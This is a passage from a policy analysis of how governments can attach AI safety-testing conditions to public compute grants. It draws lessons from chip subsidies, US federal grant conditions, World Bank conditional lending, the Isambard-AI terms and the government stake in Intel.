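High acceptance does not show that the grants caused the investment. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and Intel announced its Ohio site in January 2022, both before Congress passed the Act. The companies may have expected a subsidy, but they may also have had other reasons to build. In March 2025 TSMC promised another $100 billion of investment in the United States with no new grant, while the Trump administration was threatening tariffs on imported chips. Tariffs make it less attractive to stay away, much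 as safety rules enforced by every cloud company would make it less attractive to refuse public compute.

The childcare and profit-sharing conditions on chip grants did not affect the chips themselves, whereas a safety test can delay an AI model or force its developer to change it. The China restriction was closer to the core of the business, especially for Samsung, which has a large factory there, but Samsung still signed. A chip factory also takes years to build and cannot be moved, so the government can pay in stages and keep some influence for a decade. An AI developer might finish its training run within months and no longer need the state's computers. The chip grants were also much larger than public compute offers. Intel's alone was more than twice what South Korea plans to spend on its frontier AI programme, and Washington later converted what remained of the grant into shares.

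### Highway money and the drinking age

The federal government also attaches conditions to the money it gives American states. In 1984 Congress decided that states letting people under 21 buy alcohol would lose 5% of their federal highway money in the first year and a larger share after that. South Dakota, which let people buy weak beer at 19, sued. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the condition and described the financial pressure as mild. By the middle of 1988 every state had a minimum age of 21.

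The money at stake was less than half of one per cent of South Dakota's budget, but states had reason to comply. They were already receiving the highway money, and a governor who lost it would have had to cancel road projects or raise taxes. Complying meant little more than losing some alcohol tax revenue and annoying voters under 21. Campaigns against drunk driving were also pushing states toward a drinking age of 21, and many had already adopted it, so the threat of losing funds only partly explains why states complied.

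### Medicaid expansion

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, produced the opposite result. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to extend it to nearly all adults with incomes up to 138% of the poverty line. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that this threat was coercive. It noted that Medicaid made up more than 20% of the average state's budget and that the federal government paid at least half the cost. The ruling let states refuse the expansion and keep their existing programmes.

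When the Medicaid expansion began in January 2014, the federal government paid the full cost of covering newly eligible people, yet about half of the states stayed out. The federal share then fell in steps to 90% in 2020, while the number of participating states rose. By the end of 2025, forty states had joined and ten, including Texas and Florida, had not. If money had been the main obstacle, more states should have participated when the federal share was 100% than when it was 90%.

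In 2021 Congress raised the offer by giving any state that newly expanded Medicaid an extra five percentage points of federal funding for most of its existing programme for two years. A state with a $20 billion programme would gain about $1 billion a year. If the newly covered people cost $3 billion a year, the state would pay $300 million of that and come out about $700 million ahead in each of the two years. Twelve states had not adopted the expansion when the offer began. North Carolina's is the only legislature to have accepted since then, though voters in South Dakota approved the expansion in a referendum. Congress ended the bonus for newly expanding states from January 2026.

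Some opponents of Medicaid expansion object to a larger federal role in health care or to public insurance for adults who could work. Others expect Congress to cut the 90% federal share later and leave the state with the bill, and several states that did expand passed laws to end their participation if that happened. The second objection concerns money, but a larger grant now would do little to remove it. The evidence therefore doesn't fully show whether opponents act on principle or out of distrust, but neither objection is about the amount offered.

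Whether an offer is accepted also depends on who decides. Voters in seven states, including Idaho, Missouri and Oklahoma, approved the Medicaid expansion in referendums after their elected leaders had held back, though the federal money was no more generous than before. As with bank executives' pay, the people who first decided weighed the offer differently from the people they represented. An AI company's chief executive may dislike government testers more than its shareholders or staff do, so a government whose offer is refused might do better to make its case to the board.

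Refusing money on principle is harder for a company than for a state. Texas can keep running its existing Medicaid programme without the expansion, and its leaders may win votes by refusing. A start-up that turns down its only source of compute may have to close. Frontier developers can refuse more easily, and their founders often hold strong views about governments, secrecy and safety. Naver's refusal to rejoin the Korean competition seems to have had little to do with the amount of compute.

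An ordinary compute grant resembles the Medicaid expansion after the Supreme Court's ruling, because a developer that refuses it loses nothing it already has. Conditions on permits or tax relief that a company relies on, as the AI Now Institute proposes, are closer to the highway money, because a company that refuses them could lose an existing benefit. The ruling on coercion protects states, not companies, but companies could challenge such conditions on other grounds.

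### Why no single percentage carries over

The share of cost that the government covered does not predict how recipients responded in these cases.

| Subsidy | Size of the support | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue | Capital worth 1–3% of risk-weighted assets, at a 5% dividend | 35 of 263 approved listed banks declined |
| Location incentives | About 30% of state and local business taxes | 2–25% of firms changed their decision |
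| CHIPS Act grants | 9–13% of investment, on top of a 25% tax credit | Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Texas Instruments accepted; Microchip paused |
| Drinking age | 5% of highway money at risk | Every state complied |
| Medicaid expansion | 100% of new costs, later 90% | About half of the states refused at first, and ten still did in 2025 |

The percentages are hard to compare partly because they have different bases. The 90% for Medicaid is a share of spending that a state could avoid entirely by refusing, so even a small remaining cost can look like a burden. The 10% for TSMC is a share of the cost of a project the company largely wanted to build. In the threshold formula, C is the total cost in both cases, but the state's alternative is to spend nothing, while TSMC's is to build the same factory with a tax credit.

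A state that copied the CHIPS rate for AI would also have to decide which spending the rate applied to. Based on Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, ten per cent of its research compute would be about $1.9 billion a year. That share exceeds the 6.25% that the illustrative frontier developer needed to accept a month's delay, so it might be enough for a condition of that kind. Ten per cent of the final training run alone would be only about 1% of research compute, which would not be enough.

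The order in which recipients leave is a better guide to compute offers than any percentage. Banks with strong capital refused or repaid first, and a uniform compute offer would probably lose the best-funded developers first, the companies whose models a government most wants to test. Raising the grant for everyone is an expensive way to keep them, because the state would also overpay every start-up that was already willing to accept.

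A government could instead offer larger grants to developers with better private alternatives, which Treasury did not do for the banks. This would keep more of the strong developers on the same budget. It would also mean giving the richest companies the largest grants, which a legislature may refuse to do, and South Korea has already redesigned its frontier programme over fears of favouritism. The grant's size may hardly matter to developers that object to the tester or to the government itself. In those cases, a state could learn more by offering a different evaluator or confidential reporting than by doubling the compute.

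## After acceptance: enforcement, shifted money and changed terms

Once a developer accepts, the state has to make sure the developer keeps its promises, and the developer has to trust the state to supply the compute on the agreed terms. The developer's expectations on both points affect whether it accepts. If it thinks nobody will check its tests, it will see a testing condition as almost no burden, and if it expects the government to add demands later, it will value the offer less than the stated terms suggest.

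### How leverage shifts during a grant

A state has the most influence before it supplies the compute. A developer running 1,000 chips around the clock would use up Britain's maximum grant of 1 million GPU-hours in about six weeks. Much of the safety work, such as testing the finished model, reporting incidents and letting evaluators return after an update, comes later. By then the developer has its model, and the state can only sue or refuse further grants.

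The developer can lose leverage too, as it moves its data to the state's machines, adapts its software to their chips and promises customers a release date. Suppose that, halfway through, the remaining public hours would save it $2 million, and moving to a private cloud would cost it $1.5 million in delay and engineering work. The state could then add conditions costing the developer up to $3.5 million before leaving became the better choice. Economists call this hold-up. A developer that expects it will ask for a larger grant at the start, or keep some of its work on a private cloud so that it can leave more easily.

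### One grant or four instalments

Suppose a year's grant is worth $4 million to a developer, and the required tests and reports cost it $0.5 million a quarter. If it complies all year, it gains $2 million. If the state supplies all the compute on the first day, the developer can skip the work and gain $4 million. Concern for its reputation or fear of a lawsuit may stop it, but the grant gives it no reason to comply.

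Now suppose the state releases $1 million of compute at the start of each quarter, and every release after the first depends on a check of the previous quarter's work.

| Quarter | Saved by skipping the work | Lost later if the check catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5m | $2.0m |
| 2 | $0.5m | $1.5m |
| 3 | $0.5m | $1.0m |
| 4 | $0.5m | Nothing |

The last column is the value of the compute the developer would still have received, minus what it would have spent on compliance to get it. No release depends on the fourth quarter's work, so a developer that cares only about money skips it. The state gets $1.5 million of the $2 million of work, whereas it might have got none under the single grant.

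The check can deter the developer from skipping work without catching it every time. A 40% chance of detection is enough in the first two quarters, when more compute is at stake, and a 50% chance is enough in the third. To deter skipping in the fourth quarter, the state can hold back some compute until a final check, but a start-up short of cash would then have to pay for the last tests before receiving everything it was promised.

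Quarterly reviews fit accounting better than training, because a run on thousands of chips can't easily stop for one. If 1,000 chips stood idle for three weeks while officials read test results, the lost time would be worth about $1.4 million at October's rental prices. Checks make more sense between stages of the work, for instance after the early experiments and again before the final run.

Britain already releases some compute in steps. One route to its public supercomputers gives a project up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, according to Startup Networks. Applicants can use them to test their code before asking for more. That is 1% of the largest start-up grant, so the state risks little on an untested applicant. This step has a technical purpose, but officials could ask for a safety plan at the same point. South Korea goes further, because its teams can lose their support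 at each evaluation.

### What lenders did when governments broke their promises

Instalments work only if the funder is willing to stop paying. The best evidence comes from foreign aid. In the 1980s the World Bank began lending heavily to governments that promised economic reforms, such as freer trade or the sale of state companies. *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) studied 220 of these programmes. An evaluation department independent of the Bank's management judged that 36% had failed to achieve their reforms. For 182 of the programmes, the researchers also had records of the Bank's own work.

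| Average per programme | Successful (117) | Failed (65) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160m | $153m |
| Staff-weeks of preparation | 141 | 128 |
| Staff-weeks of supervision | 69 | 101 |
| Share with an elected government | 50% | 32% |

Failed programmes got more supervision because the Bank tried to rescue them. To allow for this, Dollar and Svensson first predicted how much supervision a loan would get from features that don't seem to affect success directly, such as the country's population, and then tested whether loans with more predicted supervision did better. Those loans did no better, and neither did loans with more preparation. Domestic politics mattered more. Political facts alone, such as whether voters had elected the government and how stable it was, predicted the right outcome for 75% of programmes, while guessing success every time would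 have been right for about 64%.

Dollar and Svensson report that the lenders paid out almost all the loans in full, even when governments had not met the conditions. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson 2006) describes a separate test on 200 programmes, in which the share of the promised money that a government received while its reforms were due was not correlated with whether it carried them out.

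These results don't prove that conditions are useless. Every programme in the data had a loan, so the researchers could not compare reform with and without one. They dropped the number of conditions from their main analysis because it showed no relationship with success, and never ran the two-stage test on it. A government facing voters over food prices is also under different pressure from a company asked for an audit. The finding that lenders kept paying is more worrying for compute programmes, because it concerns how public officials behave.

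Svensson's explanation is that aid agencies commit money to a country first and decide on payment later. By then the money has no other use, and leaving it unspent may mean a smaller budget the next year. In many departments of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, up to 40% of a year's payments went out in the last two months of the budget cycle. Only 2% of the staff interviewed there said promotions depended on how projects performed.

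A compute agency with a queue of applicants can withdraw support from a developer more easily, because it can give the hours to someone else. The EU will find it harder to withdraw support from the single winner of its frontier model competition, since it would have no model to show for the money. Svensson (2003), in *Why conditional aid does not work and what can be done*, proposed committing aid to a group of recipients and dividing it according to how well each performs. A state could promise three start-ups 500,000 GPU-hours each and divide another 1.5 million according to their audit results. Officials would then have no reason to overlook a bad audit to use up the hours. They would still need a minimum standard, in case all three did badly.

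Dollar and Svensson concluded that lenders should look for governments that already want to reform. A state that followed this advice when offering compute would often reward developers for tests they would have run anyway. But Dollar and Svensson also suggest that a conditional loan can help a sincere reformer commit itself, and that idea may be more useful for AI. Managers who want to test a model thoroughly may expect investors to press for an early release. A contract that stops the compute if they skip the tests gives them a reason to refuse, provided everyone believes the state would enforce it.

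### The tools in the Isambard terms

According to Williams (2025), in *The Isambards*, the British supercomputer Isambard-AI has 5,280 AI chips, and the government's science department allocates most of them. The University of Bristol runs the machine and publishes much of the contract. One set of terms binds the university to its funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and another binds the machine's users.

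University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* gives the funder considerable powers over the university. The funder can ask for information on results for seven years after the grant ends, inspect financial records and demand independently audited accounts. The university must report changes of ownership that affect its eligibility. If the final report is late, the funder will not consider a new application from the same grant holder. But these duties mostly cover building and running the machine, and the terms exclude users' own research from the funded project, so a developer that trained a model there would not have to meet the seven-year reporting requirement.

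The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* limit users to the project they described and forbid commercial use. Users must make useful results public and follow AI law, but the terms don't require a safety test. Companies supported by Sovereign AI presumably need different terms, since they intend to sell what they build. The table shows how well each tool would enforce a safety condition if a state added one.

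| Tool | What the published terms provide | Value for a safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Users must answer reasonable requests to verify compliance | Covers only work on this machine |
| Suspension | The university can stop a program or close an account | Strong during training, weak afterwards |
| Damages | The university can sue for its losses, including harm to its reputation | A skipped test may cause no loss that a court can measure |
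| Future grants | A late report blocks the university's grant holder from new awards | Works on developers that expect to apply again |
| Repayment | No clause in the part of the grant terms that the university publishes | None |

The missing repayment clause may matter less than it seems. A start-up that has spent its grant on a training run usually has no money to return, and a frontier developer could easily repay and leave the agreement. Suppose a frontier developer accepts $625 million of compute for a month's delay that it expects to cost $500 million. If a rival then announces a better model and the cost of waiting rises to $800 million, the developer will repay the $625 million and release its model. A penalty of twice the grant would have kept it to the agreement.

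The terms give users little protection in return. The university can change them, interrupt the service or turn the system off. In most cases its total liability is £1,000, and it keeps no backups of users' data areas. When the terms change, users must accept the new version before they can continue, according to Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Access Terms and Policies*. This is reasonable for a free academic service, but a company in the middle of a training run worth $3 million would be open to the hold-up described above. A state that wants companies to accept safety conditions should therefore probably offer them firmer promises about supply.

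### Money that moves to another project

A developer can keep every promise about a publicly funded model and still use the grant to build something the state never sees. Because money is fungible, the developer can spend the grant on the promised model and move its own money to another project.

Suppose a developer plans to spend $10 million on a customer-service model and $5 million on a model that finds weaknesses in software, which criminals could also use. The state provides $8 million of compute for the customer-service model and requires an outside test of it. The developer then needs only $2 million of its own money for that model and can spend $13 million on the other. The audit report shows full compliance. But the state has paid to test a model that already had funding, and its $8 million has in effect gone to the untested model, whose budget is now 2.6 times as large.

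Isambard's rule that users may work only on the project they described prevents them from diverting public compute hours, but it doesn't restrict how they spend their own money. A company could publish its research from Isambard and spend the savings on a commercial model in a private cloud.

Developers with little money of their own can shift the least. A start-up that would have spent $2 million of its own on a project can move at most $2 million elsewhere, whatever the size of the grant, while a frontier developer could move an amount equal to the whole grant. The state can limit the shift by paying for work the developer would not otherwise have done, but it has to know what the developer had planned, which the developer has a reason to hide.

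### Conditions on the project or the whole company

A state can avoid the problem by making its conditions apply to everything the company does. American chip subsidies include some conditions that cover only the award and others that cover the whole company. Intel may not use its award for dividends, share buybacks or factories abroad, but it can pay for those from its other income. The limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries apply however the expansion is funded.

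Conditions that cover the whole company cost the developer more, so the state has to offer more. For example, a developer might have a $150 million compute bill, a 22% private discount and five models in development, with each outside test costing it $2 million.

| Condition | Compliance cost | Threshold if the grant adds to private compute | Compute needed, at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the funded model | $2m | 1.7% | $2.6m |
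| Test all five models | $10m | 8.5% | $12.8m |
| Test all five and delay the main product, at a cost of $15m | $25m | 21% | $32m |

A start-up with one model faces the same burden under either type of terms, so a state loses nothing by asking it for company-wide terms. For richer developers, a compromise is to cover every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The software model in the example would then need a test if it exceeded that threshold, whoever paid for it.

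Company-wide conditions are also harder to check. The operator of a public machine can see how much compute a project uses, but it can't see what the company runs on Amazon's or Google's cloud. An auditor would need the company's bills from every supplier. The contract also has to bind the right company. The Isambard terms bind the legal entity that uses the machine, so a condition written the same way would bind a subsidiary but not its parent.

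### How Intel's grant became a shareholding

States break or rewrite agreements too. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion of its CHIPS Act grant. The Trump administration then agreed to pay the remaining $5.7 billion, along with $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for defence chips, in exchange for shares. Intel (2025) announced that the government would receive 433.3 million shares, 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each, when the market price was $24.80 (Fortune, 2025). Intel therefore gave up shares worth $10.7 billion for $8.9 billion that the government had already promised it as grants.

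In return, the government freed Intel from the project milestones, the duty to share cash flow above set levels and the workforce rules that went beyond existing law, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, a filing for investors. The government also paid the remaining $5.7 billion at once, so it could no longer stop payments if Intel fell behind. As a shareholder, it has no board seat and no special right to information, and it must usually vote with the board.

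The US government's Intel shares were worth about $36 billion by April 2026, a paper gain of almost $27 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Intel had received the money with "no meaningful strings attached", according to The Next Web's *US government’s Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B*. A government could likewise give up safety conditions on compute in favour of a shareholding, because public accounts show the gain on shares but not the benefit of preventing an accident.

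Intel's deal with the government has a term that could be useful in compute contracts. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, the government may buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. Using that right would have gained the government about $1.2 billion at the August 2025 share price and roughly $15 billion at the April 2026 price. A compute contract could include a similar right that applies if the developer skips an audit. This penalty would work even on a start-up with no cash, and it would grow with the developer's success.

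A company may also have to accept considerable risk. Intel placed 158.7 million shares in escrow, to pass to the government as it makes the Secure Enclave payments. If some payments never arrive, for any reason, the government still receives half of the shares linked to them for nothing. In its *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, Intel warned shareholders that the Commerce Department could amend the agreement on its own to follow changes in federal law, that a contract against the government might be hard to enforce, and that other governments might want shares in return for their grants.

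Intel may have had little choice. Shortly before the deal, President Trump had called for its chief executive to step down. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued in March 2026, calling the transaction illegal and "extortionary", according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026).

A developer that has seen this happen will value a grant at less than its face value. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that a later government will take back half of a grant's value through new conditions or a demand for shares. A dollar of promised compute is then worth 85 cents, and a developer with compliance costs of $2 million needs $2.35 million of support, 18% more than it would without that risk. The state pays this extra amount even if it never changes the terms. It can reduce the amount by promising to compensate developers for any change, which would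 persuade them much more than a liability limit of £1,000.

Some developers may expect officials to relax the terms later, for example by dropping an audit requirement once the model is popular. These developers will accept a small grant, and the state will get little in return. A government that often renegotiates therefore tends to attract the developers that least intend to comply.

### Government stakes in AI companies

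The Intel deal soon became a model for other industries. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum-computing companies $2.013 billion in return for shares (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). These companies knew before they accepted that they would have to give up shares, so they could count them as part of the compliance cost.

AI companies face more uncertainty. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported in June 2026 that officials were discussing stakes in the leading developers, though the legal mechanism was unclear. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasted Trump's idea of voluntary stakes with Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time 50% tax that the top companies would pay in shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing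 a government stake* cited a July Financial Times report that OpenAI had offered a 5% stake in itself, worth about $42.6 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted other laboratories to give similar stakes. Semafor reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta had already reacted coldly to the idea of stakes.

The government could offer or withhold more than compute. Shortly before the July report, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order, according to CTV News. If OpenAI would donate $42.6 billion of shares partly to improve relations with Washington, it values those relations far more than any compute grant on offer. The proposal is weak evidence of exactly how much it values them, since no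 deal was signed and equal gifts from its rivals would have left OpenAI's competitive position unchanged.

A compute offer can lose most of its value if accepting it makes a later government demand for equity even slightly more likely. Suppose a grant is worth $500 million to OpenAI, but accepting it raises by one percentage point the chance that the government will later insist on a 5% stake. The expected cost is $426 million, leaving a net gain of $74 million. A tax like Sanders's would not reduce the offer's value, because OpenAI would owe it whether or not it accepted the compute.

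Ownership could also make the state less willing to enforce its own conditions. If a safety delay cost a developer $500 million, a government with a 5% stake would bear $25 million of the loss, which is probably too little to influence its decision. With a 50% stake, it would bear $250 million. Sanders wants the shares to go into a fund that pays its gains to the public, so voters would lose money each time a regulator held back a model.
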